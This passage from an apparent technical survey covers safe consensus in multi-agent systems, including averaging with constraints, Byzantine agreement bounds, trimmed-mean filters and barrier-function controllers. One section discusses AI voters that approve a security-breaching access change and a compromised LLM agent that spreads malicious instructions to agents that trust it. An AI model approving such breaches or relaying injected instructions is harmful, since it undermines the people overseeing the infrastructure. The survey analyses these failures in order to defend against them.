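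The theorem depends on its premises about communication as well. If the link between the original cold stores fails permanently after the second round, controller 2 stays at 4.5, which is unsafe for store 1. Shrinking weights can also prevent agreement. If two agents without constraints give each other's values weight 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, about 29 per cent of their initial disagreement never disappears. The theorem also assumes that agents report their values truthfully.

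### Minimising a shared cost

Often some safe values are better than others. In the optimisation version of the problem, each agent $i$ has a private convex cost $f_i$, and the group looks for the common safe point with the lowest total cost. Nedić and colleagues add one step to the rule. After averaging, each agent moves its value in a direction that lowers its own cost, and only then projects:

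$$x_i(k+1) = P_{X_i}\bigl[w_i(k) - \alpha_k\, d_i(k)\bigr].$$

Here $d_i(k)$ is a subgradient of $f_i$ at $w_i(k)$, which is the gradient wherever the cost is smooth. The step sizes $\alpha_k$ must have an infinite sum, so that the agents can travel any distance. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the private costs move the agents less and less and the agents can agree. The choice $\alpha_k = 1/(k+2)$ meets both conditions.

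Nedić and colleagues prove convergence to a best common point in two cases. In the first, all agents have the same safe set and the network may change. In the second, the safe sets differ but are bounded and their intersection contains a ball, and every agent hears from every other and weights all values equally. They left the case with both different sets and a changing network to future work.

The cost step can also break a safe agreement. Suppose both cold-store controllers start at 3.5 degrees, which is safe for both, with costs $\tfrac12(x-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x-9)^2$. The best common temperature is 4. With $\alpha_0 = 1/2$, the first step takes controller 1 to 2.75 and controller 2 to 6.25. Each temperature is safe for that controller's own store but unsafe for the other. The controllers will eventually converge to 4, but a cooling unit that followed either one in the meantime would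 spoil the other store's goods.

More recent methods converge faster, but they do not remove this problem. *An Accelerated Distributed Optimization with Equality and Inequality Coupling Constraints* (2025) considers limits on the agents' combined choices, such as a cap on total power use. It proves that the violation after $N$ iterations is of order $1/N$, so reducing the violation tenfold takes roughly ten times as many iterations. The bound applies to each iterate, not to the average of all iterates so far. This improves safety because temperatures of 3 and 5 average to a safe 4 even though 5 is unsafe for store 1. *Non-Ergodic Convergence Algorithms for Distributed Consensus and Coupling-Constrained Optimization* (2025) also works with individual iterates, for agents that each have their own set. Private constraints also add computation. *Decentralized Optimization with Mixed Affine Constraints*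 (2026) finds that the complexity bounds change substantially when the agents' local constraints differ.

### Vehicles and robots

Vehicles add a further difficulty because they may overshoot their targets. *Distributed Optimal Output Consensus Control of Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Safety Constraints* (Ma, Liang and Hong, 2024) describes two drones that search for a source at the edge of a permitted zone. Each drone computes a target point by projection and flies toward it. The target never leaves the zone, but when it reaches the edge, inertia can carry the drone across. Confining the targets to a smaller fixed zone prevents this, but then the drones stop short of the source.

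They solve this by letting the inner zone grow. At first, the targets must stay well inside the real boundary. The inner zone then expands towards that boundary, slowly enough that each drone's distance from its target always stays below the remaining margin. Ma and colleagues prove that every agent's output, such as its position, always stays in the safe zone and converges to the best point, even if that point is on the boundary. In their simulation of five agents in a disc of radius 2, the margin is $0.9e^{-0.5t}$, which falls from 0.9 at the start to about 0.006 at time 10.

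The theorem requires linear dynamics, a convex, bounded safe zone that is the same for all agents, and agents that start at rest inside it. Different safe zones are left to future work, so the result does not yet cover the cold stores. The shrinking margin is also a weakness outdoors, because late in the run it leaves hardly any room for a gust of wind or an error in the model.

Model predictive control, in which an agent plans its next several moves, carries out the first few and then plans again, allows each agent to have different limits. In *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Optimal Consensus of Constrained Heterogeneous Multi-agent Systems*, by Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), the agents choose their moves and a common target at the same time. The target must be a state in which every agent can remain without exceeding its limits. This is stricter than requiring a state that every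 agent can pass through safely. For example, a small boat may be able to drift through a point in a strong current but lack the engine power to stay there.

Each plan must also end in a terminal set, where a simple fixed controller can keep the agent within its limits. An agent can then always extend its old plan, so a valid plan always exists. The terminal set serves the same purpose as a control-invariant set. Bai and colleagues prove that every agent respects its own limits throughout and that the group converges to agreement. The proof assumes linear dynamics, a connected two-way network, a valid plan at the start, sufficient overlap between the sets of possible targets, and an exact solution of the joint planning problem at every update.

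Real controllers stop computing after a finite number of iterations, and the theorem does not cover the approximate plans they produce. Since the algorithm projects every intermediate plan onto the agent's own limits, stopping early is probably more likely to prevent agreement than to make an agent break its limits. In simulation, five agents with different dynamics stayed within their limits and agreed. In a larger test, 100 identical robots met after 27 steps, compared with 87 for an earlier predictive method that penalised differences between the agents' targets but did not require them to be equal. Another earlier method, which required equal targets but did not check that every agent could hold them, also took 27. The new method's advantage is therefore that it covers agents of different kinds, which the test with identical robots could not show.

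Noroozi (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Step Model Predictive Control for Consensus*, allows one-way links that come and go. Each agent must end its plan closer to the average of its own and its neighbours' positions than it began, and inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. These conditions stop the group from spreading out, but they don't ensure that an agent that disagrees with a neighbour moves strictly inside the hull, which the convergence theorem that Noroozi uses also requires. For example, with four agents at the corners of a unit square, the agent at (0, 0) may move to (0, 0.5). Its distance from the average falls from 0.71 to 0.5, but it remains on the edge of the hull. This single step does not show that the group would never agree.

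Noroozi's remedy is to have the agent choose, among equally good plans, the one that ends farthest from the edge of the hull. This doesn't help if the only optimal plan ends on the edge. Moving into the hull is also safe only where the safe region is convex. If the four agents stand around a pit, for example, the rule moves them towards it.

Agreeing on a position can itself be dangerous. Bai and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work, and their 100 robots all meet at the same point, which real robots cannot do. For five robots, they use a formation, where the robots agree on a centre and each keeps a fixed offset from it. This gives the robots separate final positions but does not stop them from colliding on the way. An earlier controller by Niu, Abdallah and Hayajneh could also steer several vehicles into the same space. In *Consensus control with safety guarantee* (2023),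 they added a correction based on a barrier function to keep neighbouring vehicles apart.

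## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty or hostile

Averaging gives a faulty or hostile agent as much influence as an honest one. Suppose that, of the three robots on the track, the one at the 0 metre mark stays where it is instead of following the rule, either because it is hostile or because its wheel is jammed. The other two keep averaging and end up at 0 as well. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, warn that one agent can bring a whole network to any value it chooses just by holding that value constant.

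### The one-third limit

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), reduced the problem to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. They assumed that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message, which in practice requires a synchronous network, one with a known limit on delays. Messages carry no signatures, so a lieutenant can lie about what the commander told him. Under these premises, $N$ agents can cope with $B$ Byzantine agents if and only if

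$$N \ge 3B+1.$$

With three agents, one liar can prevent agreement. Suppose a commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, but lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He must obey the commander if the commander is loyal, which is possible, so he has to attack. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A lying commander can therefore make one attack and the other retreat by giving them different orders.

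The impossibility for three agents with one liar extends to larger groups. If a protocol let six agents tolerate two liars, three agents could each run two of the six programs and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit also holds for approximate agreement. Even if generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two-thirds of them must be loyal.

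With four agents, one extra round of messages is enough. The lieutenants tell each other what they heard from the commander, and each takes the majority of the three values. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two true copies, which form a majority. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants see the same three values and reach the same result. To handle up to $B$ liars, the agents repeat the relaying for a total of $B+1$ rounds. With seven agents and two liars, spreading one agent's value takes 156 messages.

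No protocol can guarantee exact agreement in fewer than $B+1$ rounds, as Anand and Pappas note in their summary of the classical results. This limit matters when the agents are moving. The car that was 15 metres from the junction and needed 10 metres to stop had half a second to spare. If a round takes 0.2 seconds, the car can complete two rounds in that time but not three, so its group can tolerate one liar but not two, however many honest cars take part.

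Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit on relaying an order. A message with $B+1$ different signatures has passed through at least one honest agent, which has sent it to everyone else. The honest lieutenants therefore agree on the order however many others lie. But if the agents then vote on everyone's proposals, a lying majority can still win with correctly signed lies.

If some agents cannot communicate directly and messages are unsigned, the network must also satisfy $B < \kappa/2$, where $\kappa$ is the connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects the network. If $2B$ agents carry all the traffic between two parts of the network, half of them can relay false messages, and the receivers cannot tell which half is faulty.

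### When messages can take any length of time

Fischer and colleagues dropped the limit on message delays. In their asynchronous model, every message eventually arrives, exactly once, but the processes have no synchronised clocks or timeouts, so they cannot distinguish a crashed process from a slow one. At most one process crashes, and none sends false messages. Even so, every deterministic protocol that rules out conflicting decisions has some run in which no process ever decides.

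A situation is undecided if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. At least one starting situation must be undecided. Otherwise, if we began with a start that leads to 0 and changed the inputs one process at a time until the start led to 1, changing some single process's input would flip the outcome. But that process may crash before it sends anything, and the others must then decide the same way in both cases, which is a contradiction. The second half of the proof shows that the network can always deliver the oldest waiting message at a moment that keeps the situation undecided. Repeating this forever delivers every message without producing a decision.

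Only liveness fails here, but where waiting is dangerous, a designer may add a deadline and a default, which can break agreement. Suppose two aircraft, A and B, follow the rule that A lands first if they have not agreed by the deadline. Just before the deadline, B decides that B lands first, but its last message to A has not yet arrived. A therefore applies the default, and both aircraft approach the runway.

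*On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual ways around the theorem. A protocol can make random choices, giving up the certainty that it will terminate. It can guarantee termination only for favourable combinations of proposals. Or its designers can assume partial synchrony, meaning that message delays are bounded after some unknown time. The agents then decide after the network settles, but an aircraft with an hour's fuel could run out before that happens.

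The one-third limit also holds under partial synchrony. An agent can wait for only $N-B$ replies, because the $B$ faulty agents may never reply. Any two sets of $N-B$ agents share at least $N-2B$ members. At least one of these must be honest to prevent conflicting decisions, so $N-2B$ must exceed $B$, which means $N > 3B$.

### Trimming the extremes

Agents that exchange numbers can use a much simpler method, which is to ignore the most extreme reports. Suppose seven drones have to agree on an altitude, and up to two may lie. They report 0, 18, 20, 21, 23, 25 and 50 metres, and the drones reporting 0 and 50 are lying. Each drone discards the two lowest and the two highest reports, then averages the remaining 20, 21 and 23 to get 21.3 metres.

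The liars do better with less conspicuous reports. If both say 24, the sorted list is 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 24, 25. The drones keep 21, 23 and 24, with a mean of 22.7, so the liars have raised the result by 1.3 metres. But nothing they report can raise it above 23 or lower it below 19.7. The highest report the drones keep is the third highest overall. With only two liars, at least one of the top three reports is honest, so the highest kept report cannot exceed every honest value. Likewise, the lowest kept report cannot be below every honest value.

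Byzantine drones can also send different values to different drones. If some honest drones receive two very low values and others receive two very high ones, they compute 19.7 and 23 metres respectively. The gap between the honest drones' values still shrinks from 7 metres to 3.3, and repeating the procedure shrinks it further.

With only six drones, two dishonest ones can prevent the other four from agreeing. Suppose two honest drones are at 10 metres and two are at 20. The dishonest drones report 10 to the lower pair and 20 to the upper pair. Each honest drone then discards the two lowest and two highest of its six values. The lower pair has 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and keeps 10 and 10, while the upper pair keeps 20 and 20, so neither pair ever moves.

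Rules of this kind form the mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) family. LeBlanc and colleagues adapted them to networks in which each agent hears only its neighbours. An agent discards up to $B$ of the values above its own and up to $B$ of those below, then takes a weighted average of the rest and its own value. If no honest agent has more than $B$ lying neighbours, this keeps the honest agents' values within the range of their starting values in every round, on any network. When the values are positions, the honest agents therefore also stay in that range as they move.

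### What trimming requires of the network

Whether agents reach agreement depends on which others each one hears. In one example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent hears everyone in its own group and two agents in the other, and $B = 2$. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, every agent discards exactly the two values from the other group, so no agent ever changes its value, even though all of them are honest. A more elaborate protocol could reach agreement on this network, because its eight agents and connectivity of 5 satisfy both classical conditions.

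Trimming requires a robust network. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own set. With $r = B+1$, that agent still has an outside value after discarding $B$ of them, so its own value moves. The filter brings the honest agents to agreement despite $B$ Byzantine agents if and only if the network among the honest agents is $(B+1)$-robust.

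In a fully connected network, this condition gives the one-third limit again. Such a network of $n$ agents is $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust, the most possible for any network of $n$ agents. If two of seven drones are liars, the five honest drones form a 3-robust network, as required, but with six drones and two liars, the four honest drones form a network that is only 2-robust.

Some lying agents have to send the same message to everyone, for instance because they broadcast by radio. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) calls these agents malicious, to distinguish them from Byzantine agents, which can send different messages to different recipients. It also notes that the filters assume a known upper limit on the number of bad neighbours.

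*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger demand on the network as the trade-off for an algorithm that takes little computation to run. Checking that a network meets the demand takes a lot of computation, because a direct test has to go through every pair of non-overlapping sets of agents, about 2.4 million pairs for 14 agents. Building a robust network is easier than testing one. For up to $B$ malicious agents, a designer can start from a small network that meets the condition and add agents one at a time, each listening to at least $2B+1$ of the existing ones. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) looks for networks that reach the maximum robustness with as few links as possible.

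LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents, of which the best-connected one was malicious. Under plain averaging, the malicious agent pulled the others outside the range of their starting values and prevented agreement. With trimming, where agents discard extreme values before averaging, the honest agents agreed on a value inside that range. The malicious agent could still bring them to any value in the range by holding its own value there.

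### Which kinds of validity keep out a dangerous value

Suppose a cable hangs at 22 metres. If the two lying drones report 22 and 50, the others keep 21, 22 and 23 and settle on exactly 22 metres. The pumps had the same problem with their forbidden gap, but here the lying drones can deliberately steer the group into the unsafe value. The table compares four kinds of validity when the honest drones propose 18, 20, 21, 23 and 25 metres.

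| Kind of validity | Requirement | Can they decide on 0 m (the ground)? | Can they decide on 22 m (the cable)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | If all honest agents propose the same value, they decide on it | Yes | Yes |
| Honest range | The decision lies between honest proposals | No | Yes |
| Honest proposal | The decision equals an honest proposal | No | No |
| External | The decision passes a test that every agent can run | No, if the test covers the ground | No, if the test covers the cable |

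Strong validity constrains the decision only when all honest agents propose the same value. If they differ, the group may decide on a value that a faulty agent proposed, as *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) notes. With only two options, though, strong validity has the same effect as requiring that an honest agent proposed the chosen option, because either the honest agents all propose the same option or each option has an honest supporter.

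Requiring that the agreed value come from an honest agent is harder to satisfy when there are more values to choose from. If there are $m$ possible values and $N \le mB$ agents, the agents can be split into $m$ groups of at most $B$, with each group proposing a different value. Whichever value is chosen, the agents that proposed it could all be liars who otherwise follow the protocol. The requirement therefore needs $N > mB$, so seven drones with two liars cannot meet it if they have four or more altitudes to choose from. Meeting it also prevents a catastrophe only if every honest proposal is safe for the whole group, which was not true of the cold stores.

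External validity is the only kind in the table that refers to the danger. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) credits Cachin, Kursawe, Petzold and Shoup with introducing it in 2001. *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) describes the test as a predicate that every process knows and can compute efficiently. In a blockchain, for example, the test rejects a block that spends the same money twice. According to *Make Every Word Count* (2022), a single honest agent is enough for external validity in synchronous networks with signatures.

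The winning value may still come from a Byzantine agent, which can propose the worst value that passes the test. If the test permits every altitude more than half a metre from the cable, the agent can propose 22.6 metres, where a gust of wind may cause a collision. Abraham, Malkhi and Spiegelman later added a limit on the probability that a Byzantine proposal wins.

All honest agents must also get the same answer from the test. This is easy for a fixed cable on a shared map but hard for a swinging crane. Lamport and colleagues describe the same difficulty when two processors read a clock as it advances, and one gets the old time while the other gets the new. The drones would first have to agree on one reading of the crane's position and then apply the test to it, and the crane may have moved by the time they act.

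A permanently acceptable default makes the problem much easier. Civit and colleagues prove that under partial synchrony with $N \le 3B$, a group can satisfy only trivial validity conditions, meaning those that some fixed decision always satisfies. If hovering is always acceptable, the drones can hover by default, however many of them lie. If the acceptable altitudes depend on what the honest drones propose, the group needs $N > 3B$.

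### Values with several coordinates

For positions in a plane or in space, the honest range becomes the convex hull of the honest proposals. Trimming each coordinate separately can put the result outside this hull. Suppose three honest drones in a diagonal corridor propose (0, 0), (5, 5) and (10, 10), and one liar reports (0, 10). Discarding the lowest and highest value of each coordinate leaves 0 and 5 for the first coordinate and 5 and 10 for the second. Averaging these values gives (2.5, 7.5), which is 3.5 metres from the centre line of the corridor.

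The agents can be certain of staying inside the honest hull only if they choose a point in the hull of every set of $N-B$ proposals, since any such set might be the honest one. Such a point may not exist if there are too few agents. For example, if four agents propose the corners of a tetrahedron and one may be lying, the point would have to be on all four faces at once, which is impossible.

Helly's theorem gives the number that is sufficient. In $d$ dimensions, a finite collection of convex sets has a common point if every $d+1$ of them do. Any $d+1$ of the hulls leave out at most $(d+1)B$ proposals between them, so with one more agent than that, at least one proposal belongs to them all. Together with the one-third limit, a synchronous group without signatures needs

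$$N \ge \max\{3B+1,\ (d+1)B+1\}.$$

If two agents are faulty or hostile, seven agents in total are enough to agree on a point in a plane, but nine are needed in three-dimensional space. In an asynchronous network, an agent can wait for only $N-B$ proposals, so even approximate agreement requires $N \ge (d+2)B+1$, or nine agents in a plane and eleven in space. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) relates similar conditions for more general spaces to the Helly numbers of those spaces.

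Finding the common region is also slow. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) calls the calculation "prohibitively expensive" and replaces it with an external test on the proposals. The result is then in the hull of all the proposals that pass the test, including any false ones.

### When agents fail together

None of these theorems requires faults to be independent, so they hold even if up to $B$ Byzantine agents conspire. Independence matters when a designer argues that more than $B$ faults are very unlikely. If three of the seven drones share a faulty altimeter and report 50 metres, while the honest ones report 18, 20, 21 and 23, trimming two values from each end leaves 21, 23 and 50. Their mean is 31.3 metres, far above every honest value.

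*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) examines how a group of AI systems that vote on changes to computer infrastructure can reach agreement correctly and still make the wrong decision. In its example, the voters check a request to give an account write access to a live system. Each voter follows the protocol and signs one vote, and enough of them approve for the change to go through, even though it breaches a security boundary.

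Suppose that a change needs $q$ approvals. Let $e$ be the largest number of non-Byzantine voters that wrongly approve the same bad change, and $u$ the largest number that fail to approve a good one. He and Yu derive three conditions:

$$q > B + e, \qquad 2q - N > B, \qquad q \le N - B - u.$$

The first blocks bad changes, the second prevents two conflicting approvals, and the third lets good changes through. With $B = 2$, $e = 3$ and $u = 1$, nine voters and six approvals satisfy all three. Treating the three mistaken voters as fully Byzantine would require 16 voters. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) do count honest but mistaken agents as Byzantine.

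Adding voters does not help if they are copies of one model, because $e$ then grows with the group. If every non-Byzantine voter makes the same mistake, $e = N - B$ and the first condition requires more approvals than there are voters. Suppose seven voters, none of them Byzantine, each have a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad change, and five approvals are required. If their errors are independent, the change passes about six times in a million. If the seven are copies that always err together, it passes 50,000 times in a million, and adding more copies does not lower that rate.

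Using different models, the obvious remedy for shared mistakes, does not guarantee that agents will make different ones. He and Yu cite Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs. Measuring how often pairs of voters err together does not show how often all of them do. If three voters each err half the time and every pair is statistically independent, all three may err together in a quarter of cases or never. A single breach can also make several agents fail together. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions to others that trust it.

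He and Yu propose estimating $e$ and $u$ on tasks with known answers, and repeating the tests every 30 days and whenever a model changes. These tests are reasonable for frequent errors but weak for catastrophes, since a shared error that occurs once in a million cases will probably not appear in a few thousand tests. A hostile agent that knows the models can also look for those rare cases and submit them. A fixed check on the proposed action does not share the voters' errors, but it works only if someone can specify in advance what counts as dangerous.

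## Keeping moving agents out of unsafe states with barrier functions

If the three robots on the track follow the averaging rule to the end, they collide near the 30 metre mark, where they are supposed to meet. Keeping them at least 1 metre apart therefore prevents full agreement. In a common design that gives the distance priority, the averaging rule computes a movement, and a second component changes it only as much as safety requires. The outer robots then come to rest near 29 and 31 metres, with the third between them.

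### How a barrier function limits the speed of approach

The second component often uses a barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe and limits how fast the system may approach the edge. For two robots on a line with a gap of $d$ metres and a minimum of 1 metre, $h = d - 1$ works. The robots must choose speeds that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

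where $\gamma$ is a rate that the designer sets. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 per second and the gap is 5 metres. Then $h = 4$, so the robots may close at up to 4 metres a second, or 2 each if they share the limit equally. At a gap of 2 metres, the limit is 1 metre a second in total. If they always use the full allowance, the gap after $t$ seconds is $1 + 4e^{-t}$. After three seconds it is 1.2 metres, and it never reaches 1.

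The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available joint action satisfies the condition. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, restate the invariance theorem that makes such functions useful. If the system starts with $h \ge 0$ and the controller always satisfies the condition, $h$ never becomes negative. The controller must also be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out sudden jumps in the action. For the condition above, the proof takes one line:

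$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(e^{\gamma t}h\bigr) = e^{\gamma t}\Bigl(\frac{dh}{dt}+\gamma h\Bigr) \ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h(t) \ge e^{-\gamma t}h(0) \ge 0.$$

The states with $h \ge 0$ therefore form a control-invariant set, and the agents can stay in it by checking one inequality at each moment, without planning ahead.

Many actions may satisfy the inequality. The usual choice is the one closest to the planned action $\hat u$, which a computer finds by solving a quadratic program, a problem with a squared cost and linear constraints:

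$$\min_u \|u-\hat u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to the barrier condition.}$$

When a robot has one neighbour, the program leaves its planned velocity unchanged if that velocity is permitted. Otherwise, it reduces the part directed towards the neighbour just enough to make the velocity permitted. Suppose a robot is 5 metres from its neighbour and plans to move at 3 metres a second towards it and 1 metre a second sideways. The program reduces the speed towards the neighbour to 2 metres a second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

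The choice of $h$ affects how cautiously the robots move. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, use the squared distance between robots minus the squared minimum distance. With the same rate, this limits the two robots' closing speed at a gap of 5 metres to 2.4 metres a second instead of 4.

### Who gives way

The barrier condition limits the sum of the two robots' approach speeds, so the robots need a rule for dividing that limit between them. Grover and colleagues give each robot half. In an earlier paper, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) divided the limit in proportion to braking power, so a robot that brakes twice as hard as its neighbour gets two-thirds of it.

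Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2023), in *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation*, let the shares depend on danger. They add up the risk $R_i$ that agent $i$ faces from all other agents and give it the share

$$\omega_i = \frac{R_j}{R_i+R_j}$$

of the allowance it divides with agent $j$. If robot 1 faces three times as much risk as robot 2, it may approach at 1 metre a second and robot 2 at 3. The more endangered robot thus moves more cautiously. The agents exchange no messages, but each must observe every agent's position and velocity, and both members of a pair must arrive at the same risks. If each robot believed that the other faced three times its own risk, both would take three-quarters and close at 6 metres a second. The guarantee also holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent. Since the constraint applies moment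 by moment, it does not limit the probability of a violation over a whole run to 5 per cent.

Every such division fails if one agent does not do its part. Suppose robot 2 ignores the rule and drives at 4 metres a second, while robot 1 uses its half of the allowance. The gap falls below 1 metre after 0.8 seconds, and the robots collide after 1.1 seconds. Robot 1 obeys its constraint throughout, but until the gap is below the minimum, that constraint can only require it to stop, not to retreat.

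Robot 1 could instead take full responsibility and allow for anything robot 2 might do. If robot 2 approached at 4 metres a second, robot 1 would have to be stationary when the gap was 5 metres and reversing at 2 metres a second when it was 3 metres. Robot 1 would eventually have to reverse at almost 4 metres a second, so it would need to be capable of that speed and have a clear road behind it.

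*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with groups that include agents that cannot be controlled, such as pedestrians and human drivers. The barrier is coupled, meaning it depends on the states of several agents. Each controllable agent estimates every agent's state from its observations and the messages it receives, and uses these estimates to compute its own version of the barrier. A correction term keeps this version slightly below the true value. If at least one agent keeps its version non-negative, the true barrier is positive and the whole group is safe.

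The proof requires a connected network in which at least one controllable agent observes each uncontrollable one. Movements must have bounded effects, the barrier must be smooth, and the group must start strictly inside the safe set. Every controllable agent must also know the barrier's formula and current value, which Peng and colleagues consider reasonable because robots can measure distances directly. The proof also assumes that each agent's quadratic program always has a solution. This is its weakest point, because a robot in a corner cannot escape a faster one. In their one simulation, three controllable robots and one uncontrollable robot moved among three obstacles without a violation, but the uncontrollable robot had the same speed limit as the others.

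### When the premises fail

The invariance theorem assumes that the model predicts the motion exactly. If a wind pushes the two robots together at an extra 0.5 metres a second, the gap can shrink to 0.5 metres instead of 1. In general, an unmodelled closing speed $w$ can bring the gap as much as $w/\gamma$ below the minimum. A designer who knows the largest possible $w$ can add the corresponding $w/\gamma$ to the minimum distance.

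Errors in the robots' estimates have a similar effect. If their sensors overstate the gap by 0.3 metres, the robots can end up 0.7 metres apart. Late updates can be worse, because the theorem assumes continuous control. If the robots are 5 metres apart, start closing the gap at 4 metres a second and recompute only after 1.5 seconds, they would collide before the update, since they would cover 6 metres in that time.

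The simple barrier also treats speed as something a robot can change at will. To follow the limit from a gap of 5 metres, each robot must at first brake at 2 metres a second every second. If each can manage only 0.5, they need 8 metres to stop from a closing speed of 4 metres a second, and there are only 5 metres between them. The 2019 paper by Grover and colleagues builds the brakes into the barrier:

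$$h = \sqrt{2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)(d-D)} - v,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the greatest decelerations, $D$ is the minimum distance and $v$ is the closing speed. The weaker brakes then allow only 2.8 metres a second at a gap of 5 metres, from which the robots can just stop in time.

High-order barrier functions, which Ahmad and colleagues use, handle acceleration differently. When agents control their acceleration, the first derivative of $d - 1$ contains only speeds, so the condition has to use the second derivative as well. With both rates set to 1, it becomes

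$$\frac{d^2h}{dt^2} + 2\frac{dh}{dt} + h \ge 0.$$

The theorem then requires a stricter starting condition, with the robots far enough apart and their closing speed no greater than $h$.

All these conditions help only if the quadratic program has a solution. When it has none, the theorem no longer applies, and the controller needs another rule for choosing an action.

### Deadlock at the edge of the safe set

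Robots that satisfy every barrier condition may still never reach their goals. If each of the two robots on the line has its goal behind the other, they approach, slow down and stop 1 metre apart. Grover and colleagues prove that this deadlock occurs however strongly each controller steers towards its goal, because neither the planned velocity nor the correction has a sideways component. They prove the same for three identical robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have goals on the far side of its centre.

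Their analysis shows where the robots stop. A robot that has halted short of its goal must have at least one neighbour at exactly the minimum distance, since otherwise the program would let it move. Deadlock therefore lies on the boundary of the safe set. There, each robot satisfies

$$k\,(g_i-p_i) + \frac12\sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(p_i-p_j) = 0,$$

where $p_i$ is its position, $g_i$ its goal and $k$ the strength of its controller. The sum runs over the neighbours at the minimum distance, and the multipliers $\mu_{ij}$ are never negative. Grover and colleagues interpret this as a balance of forces, in which the goal pulls the robot forward and its neighbours push it back like springs.

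Three robots can form four such patterns of contact, and four robots can form 18. The lower bound for ten robots is about two million, so a designer cannot prepare a separate way out of each.

Exact symmetry is rare outside a simulator. In experiments with two wheeled robots, deadlock required perfect alignment. Sensor noise made this hard to achieve, so the researchers had to place the robots in deadlock to test a remedy. But three robots did get stuck in the laboratory and had to be freed by hand.

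A small random push can end a deadlock, but the robots may fall back into it, and the push may bring them closer than the minimum distance. Grover and colleagues have the robots detect that they have stopped short of their goals, rotate around their common centre until they have swapped places, and then continue. They prove that two robots reach their goals without falling back into deadlock, and describe the extension to three as trivial. The three-robot method applies only when every pair is at the minimum distance. Their model has no speed limits and assumes enough empty space for the rotation. The robots must also rotate in the same direction. Since they stay at exactly the minimum distance while they rotate, any tracking error that brings them closer violates the safety constraint.

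### Constraints that conflict in dense traffic

If every gap is at least the minimum, robots that can stop instantly can always satisfy equally shared constraints by standing still. Vehicles that cannot stop instantly may be unable to avoid one neighbour without hitting another. For example, a car between a braking lorry and a tailgater may need to brake to avoid the lorry and accelerate to avoid the tailgater.

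Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, using simulated air taxis that cannot fly slower than 60 knots. In one example, three aircraft start in a state from which any two of them alone could avoid a conflict. All three try to keep apart but still come closer than the safety distance. Engineers call such a starting state a leaky corner.

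Computing the true safe set for the whole group would prevent this, but the grid it requires grows too quickly with the number of agents. For just two air taxis, the calculation took up to an hour on a graphics processor.

Choi and colleagues look for states in which conflicts cannot arise. An aircraft is free of conflicts if each pair is safe and at most one neighbour is close enough for its worst possible move to cause a violation. The aircraft can cooperate with that neighbour while the others avoid it. However, this condition covers only one aircraft's encounters, so its neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with each other.

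The method has three layers. The first is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty when an agent has more than one approaching neighbour within the conflict range. The second picks the most urgent neighbour, and the third, a barrier-based filter, corrects the action for that pair. The formal guarantee covers only pairs of agents.

They trained air taxi policies with four aircraft, then tested them with eight aircraft merging into one corridor and 16 in two crossing corridors. Each method had 25 random runs. A near-collision is a recorded moment when two aircraft are less than the required 1,500 feet apart.

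| Training method | Merging: near-collisions | Merging: mean travel time | Crossing: near-collisions | Crossing: mean travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 0.055% | 676 s | 0.058% | 987 s |
| Filter only | 0.042% | 618 s | 0.129% | 781 s |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 0.021% | 451 s | 0.056% | 661 s |

The layered method was the fastest in both tests. Compared with the policy trained without any safety measures, it clearly reduced near-collisions in the merging test but had about as many in the crossing test. In the merging test, its aircraft spent more time with several neighbours in the conflict range (3.2 per cent against 2.4), so avoiding crowded encounters cannot fully explain the improvement.

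The percentages look small because they are shares of recorded moments. In a 451-second flight, 0.021 per cent is about a tenth of a second. With one reading a second, up to one flight in ten could contain a near-collision.

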